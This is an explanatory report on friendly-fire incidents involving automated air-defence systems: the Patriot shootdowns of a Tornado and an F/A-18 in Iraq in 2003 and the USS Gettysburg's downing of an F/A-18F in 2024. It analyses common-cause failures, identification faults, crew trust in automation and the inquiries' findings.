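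A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables or misleads several safeguards at once. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left sealing rings off the oil plugs on every engine. Safeguards against friendly fire have the same weakness. When a person checks a computer's work but relies on the computer's label, the second check adds less protection than an independent one would.

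The calculation has a published basis. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the chance of destroying a warhead as

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

where P(track) is the chance that the defence detects, tracks and classifies the warhead correctly and that its command system works, k is the chance that one interceptor hits, and n is the number of interceptors. With P(track) at 0.95, k at 0.8 and two shots, K is 0.912, which leaves the same 8.8%. Wilkening concludes that firing more interceptors cannot improve a defence without limit.

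For layers with separate sensors, Wilkening multiplies the leakage rates, as in the 4% calculation. This assumes that failures common to both layers are negligible, and Wilkening notes that there are few ways to test the assumption under realistic wartime conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a THAAD or Navy layer above a layer of PAC-3 interceptors faces 100 warheads over a whole war. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the defence must keep each warhead's chance of getting through to about 0.7% or less. The example holds only if errors common to both layers stay below about 0.1%, and the invented 5% above is fifty times that limit. The paper predates today's interceptors, but the problem does not depend on how good they are.

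### When connection corrects errors

Connecting systems can also reveal mistakes. A Patriot crew may see an object that looks like a missile, while a ship watching from another side sees it turn slowly like an aircraft. Sharing the two views would expose the conflict before anyone fired. Radars also measure distance more accurately than direction. At 100 kilometres, a direction error of a tenth of a degree shifts an object's measured position sideways by about 175 metres. A second radar viewing the object from the side can correct much of that error with its own distance measurement. Similarly, Wilkening writes that decoys are easier to tell from warheads when the defence combines radar with infrared sensors or sees the object from several angles.

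Whether sharing helps overall depends on what happens when the sensors disagree. The next table is for the same two layers as the earlier example, on the assumption that each sensor's track fails for 5% of missiles, independently of the other's.

| Arrangement | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|
| Each layer uses its own sensor | 5.8% |
| Both layers use the same single sensor | 8.8% |
| Both layers use a merged track that is good if either sensor is right | 4.2% |
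| Both layers use a merged track that is bad if either sensor is wrong | 13.4% |

The networks in the last two rows have the same sensors, interceptors and amount of connection, and differ only in whether the software and crew can recognise and ignore the bad data. Normal accident theory gives reasons to fear that a real network would behave like the one in the final row, while high-reliability theory gives reasons to hope it would behave like the one above. Neither theory can show which is closer to reality. Real networks probably fall between the two, perhaps handling a faulty radar well and a misleading label badly.

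Perrow later wrote that his theory suits single systems whose parts are rigidly linked, but that several such systems may be loosely connected in a "web" that offers alternative paths when something breaks. His evidence was the changeover to the year 2000, when, after much testing and repair, many computers failed but their failures stayed isolated. IBCS resembles such a web when it loses a radar and reroutes data from another, but rerouting does not help when a radar that is still working reports an aircraft as a missile.

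## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had labelled as missiles. Three airmen died. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

Patriot's task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Patriot engaged nine, and the Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

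No Iraqi aircraft flew. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when almost by definition every aircraft was American or British. The crews fired because they thought the aircraft were missiles.

Patriot crews already had reason to doubt their screens. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes missile tracks appearing in Kuwait before the war when nobody had fired anything. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer on the site could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise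 recognising them. In another report, quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), Riggs puts the number of false tracks in the hundreds and says that crews had only malfunctioning mobile phones to check targets with other batteries.

A Patriot unit in Jordan had encountered the same problem months earlier, but the warning did not reach Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper, lists this failure to share information among the war's lessons. It also records that units worked out how to fit their defences together "on the fly".

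The problem predated 2003. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriots fired 22 or 24 interceptors at nonexistent targets in the first days of the 1991 Gulf War. Stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming pods, airport radars and other equipment entered through the unshielded back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software treated them as targets. The Army changed the software, improvised shrouds for the radars and had crews switch to manual engagement. The Pentagon found no evidence of further shots at false targets after 23 January 1991.

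### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot interceptor struck a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's inquiry. The Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, had just begun to descend and was at about 5,500 metres when it was hit. The battery's screen had shown it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the Patriot crew. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

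The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had based the criteria on many such missiles from around the world, making them broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source likewise complained to FlightGlobal (2004) that many coalition aircraft could meet Patriot's criteria.

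The Tornado's transponder should have prevented the mistake, but it had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Crews had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure.

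The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the air. The poor link may also explain why the battery had not received the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. If so, the late shipment weakened two safeguards and was a small common-cause failure. The missing codes may not have mattered that night, though, because the battery could still send encrypted Mode 4 queries, and a power failure that silenced the whole transponder would have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

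Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The RAF inquiry says about a minute. FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, with the Tornado 25 kilometres away and up to 50 tracks on the crew's screens. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. These figures may measure different parts of the engagement. The crew faced a deadline because the system had misclassified the Tornado, which was flying home and was not going to hit the battery. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

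US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry agreed that a transponder reply would have prevented the shot. However, transponders fail, and this failure would not have been fatal without the broad criteria and the rules that let the crew fire when those criteria were met. The British account is more useful because it also includes the causes that the US Army could correct.

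### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had fire units put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s from central Iraq back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The sequence below combines Hawley's account, Riggs's unnamed sources, and Central Command's findings as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

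1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command post. There was no missile. Hawley says the false track was later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment.
2. The command post also designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected what looked like the same missile. According to Riggs's sources, its computer predicted that the missile would land on the battery itself.
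4. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, in Central Command's words.
5. The tactical director, the officer controlling engagements from the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot.
6. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified the track as one. Standby was the only thing preventing a launch. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired.
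7. A pair of PAC-3 interceptors flew towards the predicted position of the missile. Near the end of their flight they turned on their own seekers, found no missile, and found White's aircraft.
8. The battery's radar showed that the target had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated.

The commanders' precaution meant that, with the system in automatic and the launchers on standby, an ordinary order to ready a launcher was in effect an order to fire. Hawley writes that the tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under the pressure of the moment.

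The Washington Post's report instead describes the order as a command to launch two missiles. If that is right, there was no misunderstanding about the mode. Hawley's version is more convincing, partly because ten months before Central Command published its summary, Riggs's sources had described an order to bring the launchers up, which "cocked the gun".

Riggs's sources also say that a crew member could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. Another battery, about 160 kilometres further south, had more time. The second F/A-18 also appeared on its screen as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 supposed missiles at once and lost contact with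 the command post. Its officers had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system enough.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that interference between two similar radars following one aircraft could have produced the false track. If one radar processes the other's echo as its own, and that echo arrives a tenth of a millisecond late, the radar registers a false object 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. For an aircraft 30 kilometres away and 9 kilometres up, the false object would appear on the same line of sight, 45 kilometres away and 13.5 kilometres up. Postol calculated that, with the right spacing between the radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent could closely match those of an Iraqi ballistic missile.

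This idea could reconcile two official accounts. Central Command found that operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, while Hawley describes a false track with no object behind it. A false track created by the radar reflection from White's aircraft would fit both. The idea has some support from the Army's own air and missile defence command, which, according to the Arms Control Association, wrote in its history that interference between electronic signals could have contributed to the loss. But the mechanism remains a guess, as Postol's title indicates.

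In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Postol also argues that there was a separate problem with the interceptors, because two of them made large course corrections to reach aircraft that were not on the paths the interceptors had been sent to intercept. An interceptor that searched a smaller part of the sky might have missed White, but it might also have missed a real warhead whose predicted path was slightly wrong.

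### The F-16 that fired back

A Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado because they thought it was an anti-radiation missile. The next day, 24 March, an American pilot fired a real anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar. Central Command said, in a statement carried by Fox News, that the radar had locked on to the pilot's F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. The missile damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board, the attack was on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". A pilot's warning equipment can show that a missile radar is tracking the aircraft without showing whose radar it is.

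Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds, without giving a source, that the battery's crew had taken cover and left the system to run automatically, and that the system had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If this is true, the pilot was the only person involved who could make a decision.

By then, many allied pilots feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile, according to a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth quoted in Trench Art's article on the F-16 incident. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some made violent turns, dropped clouds of metal strips to confuse the radar and asked controllers to have the battery break its lock. The Air Force said that the F-16 pilot had not known the radar was American, while another F-16 pilot remarked that there was now one fewer radar to target them.

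The F-16 and the Patriot battery had no data link between them, but each affected the other through radar signals alone. Evasive flying could make this worse, because Patriot's computer identifies objects by their flight path, which a sudden turn or dive changes.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board's investigation ran from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but it published a short summary in January 2005. In the summary, the board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

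The Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of identification friend or foe (IFF), "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A plausible reason is that IFF needs working equipment on both the aircraft and the ground, so no single programme was responsible for the result. Government Executive reports that in earlier exercises, so many units queried the same aircraft that they overloaded its transponder, which could cause identification to fail.

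The Board wrote that in 2003 the links, track matching and overall design for sharing information among Patriot, Aegis and AWACS radar aircraft were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that these systems routinely exchange data and share a common picture. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

Patriot ran largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The Board rounded this to a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. It wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over the system.

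### How a rare error becomes likely

The Board also noted that with about 60 fire units and 41,000 flights, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. It did not publish a calculation, but its figures allow a rough one.

If each of the 41,000 flights had passed within view of all 60 fire units once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. At one wrongful shot per million observations, the expected number of shootdowns is 2.46, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,460,000, or about 91%. Most flights would have come near far fewer fire units, so the table also gives lower figures.

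| Fire units that observe each flight | Observations | Chance of a shootdown at 1 error in 100,000 | At 1 in a million | At 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,460,000 | Almost 100% | 91% | 22% |
| 10 | 410,000 | 98% | 34% | 4% |
| 1 | 41,000 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |

Testing Patriot against 10,000 friendly aircraft without an error would have revealed little about whether it was safe enough for the 2003 Iraq war. If the system made one error per 100,000 friendly aircraft, a test of that size would have a 90% chance of finding no errors.

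The calculation treats each observation as independent, but every battery used similar software, and false tracks could appear in groups, as the 15 on one screen did. More importantly, the computer's mistakes were fairly common. If false tracks appeared hundreds of times and only two friendly aircraft were shot down, crews or circumstances kept about 99% or more of these mistakes from causing a shootdown. This estimate relies on one reporter's count, and some of the false tracks appeared before the war, when crews had less reason to fire. Still, it suggests that "one in a million" is the failure rate of the computer and the crew together, and that the crews did much to keep it low.

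By the Army's own figure, 18% of engagements by American Patriot units were against friendly aircraft (Hawley counts two, along with nine against ballistic missiles). That rate alarmed Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. But it is a poor measure of the danger to any one pilot, which was far lower, at two losses in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500.

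The 18% also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriots had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been 2%. With nine missiles, a 1% share would have required Patriot to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the long-run share precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

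### An officer's blame and Hawley's objection

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the engagement. It found that enough evidence was available after the launch to abort the interceptors. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. In Hawley's view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged their faith in the system.

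Parts of the board's report support this objection. Hawley quotes its finding that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board also criticised training that relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. These views are hard to reconcile with treating one officer's failure to overrule the system as a personal fault. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and the Army had not included it in operators' training. Hawley traced the crews' trust in the machine to such decisions, some made years earlier.

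The board's best evidence is that a battery further south, with the same equipment and the same kind of track, checked the flight data and correctly held its fire. But that crew had more time and no computer warning that a missile was about to hit them. Their example shows that the mistake was avoidable in principle, but not that the tactical director had a fair chance to avoid it in the seconds after launch.

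It is unclear whether the reprimand was issued. The Washington Post quoted a Central Command spokeswoman in December 2004 as saying that "no disciplinary action was warranted". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command also found violations of standard launch procedures but did not identify them in its summary.

The causes only partly fit Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Nobody seems to have foreseen how standby, automatic mode and a routine order would combine. But the Army had known about false tracks since 1991, and if it had acted on that knowledge, it might have stopped the sequence of events before it reached the tactical director.

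### More connection and more control

The Defense Science Board asked for both better links between air-defence systems and more operator control over each battery. The two shootdowns show why either change alone would be a poor remedy.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated. An AWACS aircraft, or a shared picture showing where returning aircraft were, could have given the crew a reason to doubt the label. In the F/A-18 case, the units were connected, which made things worse because each report of the missile made the others more believable. The units had separate radars, but if the radars were interfering with each other, their reports were not independent. The units lacked information from a different kind of source, such as the aircraft's own reported position or a controller who knew that two Navy jets were on their way home.

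More operator control would have helped in both cases only if the crews had enough information to make a decision. An operator who must approve a shot and sees only a missile symbol will usually approve it. Links can supply the missing context, but they also give operators more tracks to watch and more conflicts to resolve. The Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, which would leave operators with more to check and less time to check it. Its summary doesn't say how to divide that time.

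An Army briefing on lessons from the war, described by Government Executive, made more cautious recommendations: manual operation, safe areas agreed in advance for friendly aircraft, and every effort to avoid batteries working alone. The Defense Science Board also favoured protected return corridors. These still work when a transponder or data link has failed, but an enemy who discovers a corridor can try to use it. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software to classify and correlate objects better. The RAF decided to check every aircraft's IFF by radio query after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that any failure triggered a cockpit warning.

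### The withdrawal of engagement authority

Immediately after the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Trench Art reports that commanders also barred fully automatic operation and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

The Air Force's order moved the decision to engage further from the battery, over communications that had already proved weak. The Defense Science Board later advised the opposite, giving the people at the battery more control. The order protected pilots, but Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 within roughly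 90 seconds. A request to a distant headquarters could take up much of that time.

The order's effect on missile defence was never tested, because no more ballistic missiles came that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley calls this luck. The potential harm was large. Riggs reports that commanders credited a Patriot shot on 20 March with protecting an assembly area that held 4,000 soldiers and a hundred helicopters. The order was probably a reasonable risk a few weeks into the war, when Iraqi missile attacks were few and friendly aircraft were overhead day and night. It would have been a much worse risk on the first day of the invasion, or against an enemy with hundreds of missiles.

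### What the inquiries could establish

The two losses left very different amounts of evidence. For the Tornado, RAF investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. They could rule out that the navigator had switched off the transponder. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts records that the inquiry still took 12 months, partly because American technical data did not arrive in a format that British systems could use.

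Riggs reports that none of the Patriot battalion's electronic data recorders were working when the F/A-18 was shot down. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and spares were scarce. Investigators therefore had to rely heavily on crews' memories of a few seconds in the middle of the night. Central Command took 20 months to publish a summary, which did not explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board, which could see classified evidence, wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

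Witnesses and equipment can still show which mode a battery was in, which codes it held, and who gave an order and in what words. The findings about automatic mode and the launchers rest on this kind of evidence and are fairly secure. The cause of the false track is less certain. Interference had caused Patriot errors before, and the batteries were close together, but without recordings nobody could compare the signals the radars received with the track the computer produced. If interference was not the cause, changes to radar spacing and frequencies would have left the real fault in place.

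The British list of eight factors records what was present when the Tornado was lost, but not how much each factor mattered. To judge how dangerous the broad missile criteria were, for example, investigators would need to know how many other returning aircraft had met them and landed safely.

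## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two interceptors at two American F/A-18F jets that were about to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first interceptor destroyed one jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed just behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the area for about a year.

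After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board had asked for air-defence systems that shared a common picture. The Gettysburg had the equipment for this, including what the American Homefront Project (2025) described as the latest version of Aegis. The ship could recognise friendly aircraft through Link 16, the Cooperative Engagement Capability and Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF newer than the Mode 4 that had performed badly in Iraq. All three had been having problems, but the sailors on watch that night believed Link 16 and IFF were working.

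The Navy released its 152-page investigation, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, on 4 December 2025 with heavy redactions. The findings on technical faults and the sequence of events are largely public, but those on discipline are not.

### A cruiser that had been elsewhere

The Gettysburg was the strike group's air and missile defence commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). Its captain, Justin Hodges, was therefore responsible for defending the carrier and the other ships as well as his own. But an air warfare commander aboard the Truman controlled the fighters, Shukla explains in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who worked from the redacted investigation, sees this split as a weakness because the two commanders had to keep each other informed at all times.

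The Gettysburg and its strike group had had little practice together. Investigators found that the cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Shukla reports that the two were together on 23% of flying days in the first three months of the deployment. The Truman entered the Red Sea on 14 December and the Gettysburg followed on the 18th, three days before the group's first strike on Yemen.

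The planning for that strike did not make up for the time apart. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence command attending the briefing. The Gettysburg's crew received a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for defensive fighters, the zones where both fighters and ships' missiles could engage targets, and the ranges at which responsibility for a target would pass from one to the other.

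### The night of 21 December

The timeline below combines Shukla's account with those of TWZ, Marine Corps Times and The Washington Times (2025). Times are in UTC, three hours behind local time in Yemen.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49–17:11 | Defensive fighters take off from the Truman, followed by an E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft with a large radar. The E-2D starts a Cooperative Engagement Capability network. |
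| About 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16. The outage lasts until just after 21:00. |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off. |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles about 320 kilometres away. |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft have released their weapons and begin to return. The E-2D tracks eight more threats, and commanders reassign some of the strike and refuelling aircraft to defend against them. |
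| 21:09 | Two ships each fire an interceptor at an incoming missile. |
| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft lands. Some defensive fighters, the refuelling aircraft and the E-2D are still in the air. |
| Before 23:23 | The Gettysburg reduces its radar coverage so that its helicopter can land. The E-2D has trouble with its own radar. A new watch takes over in the cruiser's combat information center, the room from which the crew fight the ship. |
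| 23:23 | The crew detect two incoming tracks. |
| 23:24–23:25 | The ship announces on the radio that it is engaging, and fires the first interceptor. |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires the second. |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols on what the screens had shown as a missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us." |
| Until about 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. |

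The change of tasks at 20:03 mattered because it affected which aircraft would be in the air later. The Houthis had responded sooner than expected, and the carrier needed more aircraft to chase drones and missiles. Hodges told investigators he was "surprised" by the change, and called superiors to object. By the time the last jets came home, people aboard the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The strike aircraft had, but the two F/A-18s, one of which had been refuelling the other, were still in the air.

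Marine Corps Times reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" on the cruiser's screens, meaning that nobody had identified them. The crew had spent hours under attack and believed that no friendly aircraft were left, so they took the jets for missiles. A US official said the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

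The jets were flying more like aircraft than missiles. Shukla puts the first at 300 knots and about 600 metres up, already in contact with the carrier's approach controllers, and the second nine kilometres behind it at about 1,500 metres. Three hundred knots is less than half the speed of sound, and many anti-ship cruise missiles fly nearly twice as fast as the first jet and much lower. The investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets to be friendly. Speed and height were presumably among them, and neither depended on IFF or a data link.

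The first crew saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. They ejected after the interceptor turned towards them, about three seconds before it hit, according to an early account in The Maritime Executive. The second crew saw the explosion and then another interceptor coming at them, and its pilot lit the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle.

Accounts of the second missile differ. The Washington Times reports that it deactivated before impact, and Fine Day Radio reports that the ship stopped it. The aircrew told investigators that its motor burned out and that it shook the jet as it passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 20 to 35 metres) behind them. The ship may have cut off the missile's guidance when it was already close, in which case the news reports and the aircrew's account are both partly right. If not, the crew survived through their own flying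 and some luck.

The helicopter was also in danger. It was approaching the Gettysburg's deck when the first launch overwhelmed the pilots' night-vision goggles, and the ship waved it off to one side. According to Business Insider, the helicopter's commander told investigators that nobody gave a warning before the shot.

The order to cease fire took almost five minutes, and most of that delay came after both interceptors had left the ship. An order would have had to come within about 40 seconds to prevent the second launch. The rest of the delay chiefly endangered a third friendly aircraft, which the crew had also targeted but did not fire on. TWZ adds that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, so at least some people had understood the mistake before anyone with authority acted on it.

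### Four faults in identification

IFF was the most direct way to recognise the jets. In a passage TWZ quotes, watchstanders (the sailors on duty at the ship's consoles) reported several intermittent IFF failures. The passage names four without explaining them, but their effects on the picture on the screen can be roughly inferred.

- **Stale IFF video.** The display kept showing an old reply. An operator would see a friendly symbol where an aircraft had been, and perhaps none where it now was.
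- **Missing Mode 5 video.** The aircraft's encrypted reply did not appear. To the operator, an aircraft that had answered looked the same as one that had stayed silent.
- **IFF that did not correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability.** The computer has to attach each IFF reply to the right one of the network's composite tracks, and here it failed to do so. The ship could therefore receive a valid reply and still display the aircraft's track without a friendly label.
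- **Spiral tracks.** The name suggests that the plotted position curled away from the aircraft's real path. A reply in the wrong place is hard to match with a radar track, so this fault could have made the third one worse.

Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 "casualties" a day during the week before the shootdown. The Navy uses "casualty" for a malfunction that affects a unit's main mission and takes more than a short time to fix. The design specification called for none. In the last five hours before the shootdown, Mode 5 failed five more times, and each failure was followed by a reset. That is about twice the previous week's rate, if the crew counted casualties and failures in the same way.

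Link 16 should have provided a second way to identify the jets as friendly, because aircraft use it to report their own position and identity in precise participant location and identification (PPLI) messages. The link had come back more than two hours before the shots, so the evening's long outage does not by itself explain why the jets lacked a friendly label. But the investigators listed a separate "PPLI issue" among the Gettysburg's defects and found that the link had been deteriorating for weeks.

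*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay published by Station HYPO, offers a possible explanation for both problems. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it in early 2025, months before the Navy released anything, and relied on people familiar with parts of the case. According to Eyer, three types of message kept getting stuck in the Aegis software that assembles the ship's air picture: Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and reports from the electronic-warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He writes that the Navy had known of the electronic-warfare fault since 2021 and had delivered the software without telling the crew about any of the three faults.

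The investigators confirmed part of this account, the trouble with IFF and PPLI, and Navy officials later acknowledged faults in the Aegis code. The allegations that the Navy rushed the software and did not disclose its faults rest on Eyer's unnamed sources. Eyer also reports hearing that the first jet was not transmitting on Link 16. That would put one of the faults in the aircraft, but the investigators counted the PPLI problem among the ship's defects, so the ship is the more likely source.

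It is unclear whether the Cooperative Engagement Capability was working. Eyer says it was down, and that it would otherwise have identified the jet independently of everything else. But in Shukla's timeline the E-2D started a network at 17:11, and the watchstanders' complaint about correlation implies that the system was running on the Gettysburg at least some of the time. It may have worked early in the evening and failed later. In either case, it did not supply the missing label.

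### Why the crew trusted their screens

Many people on the ship knew that IFF was unreliable, and several watchstanders told investigators so. But the watchstanders on duty at 23:23 did not know that it was failing, and the investigators attributed the shootdown partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

The change of watch partly explains this. The Washington Times reports that it took place while the jets were returning, and that the new operators had not heard about the malfunction. The faults were also intermittent. Each reset seemed to fix them, and an operator who sees friendly symbols on some aircraft has reason to think the system is working. The most serious problem is that a missing reply produces no error message, so the screen shows only an aircraft that hasn't answered.

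The crew also did not report the last five failures. The strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every American ship. If the crew had reported the failures, the staff on the carrier would have known that the cruiser in charge of air defence could not reliably recognise their aircraft.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this false belief could matter. Suppose a crew initially think an approaching object is ten times as likely to be a returning jet as a missile. A missile never answers IFF. If IFF fails for one friendly aircraft in 100, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, making a missile ten times as likely as a jet. If IFF fails for one in five, silence multiplies the odds by only five, and a jet is still twice as likely. Looking at the same symbol, a crew that assumed the first failure rate would shoot, while a crew that assumed the second would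 wait.

A missing Link 16 position makes the crew's error larger. Suppose they think that IFF and Link 16 each fail for one friendly aircraft in 100, independently of each other. They would then conclude that the absence of both signals multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 10,000. But if a single software fault keeps both signals off the screen for one friendly aircraft in five, the absence of both multiplies the odds by only five, the same as the absence of one.

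Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That description is fair, but it is weaker as a criticism of the sailors at the consoles, because nobody had told them which parts of the technology to doubt.

### Safeguards that failed together

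On paper, the jets had at least seven protections. The table includes two details that come only from Eyer's sources, and it marks them.

| Safeguard | How it should have helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | The jets' coded replies mark them as friendly | Intermittent faults kept replies off the screen or away from the right track |
| Link 16 | The jets broadcast who and where they are | The ship had a defect affecting these messages |
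| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Other units' radar data and identifications back up the ship's own | IFF did not correlate with it, and it may have been down (Eyer) |
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | A continuous track keeps the label it received earlier | The ship reduced coverage for the helicopter |
| The E-2D | A crew overhead watches the same aircraft from another angle | Its radar had problems |
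| Electronic-warfare operators | They recognise the jet's radar emissions | One did, but the report got stuck in the computer (Eyer) |
| The strike group's staff | They know who is landing and can overrule the cruiser | Nobody with authority did so in time |

IFF, Link 16 and the electronic-warfare reports use separate antennas and radio signals, but aboard the ship their data all go to the same Aegis software, which determines what appears on the operators' screens. If Eyer is right about the stuck messages, a common-cause failure at that point disabled all three together, so a working transponder and data link would not have made a pilot any safer.

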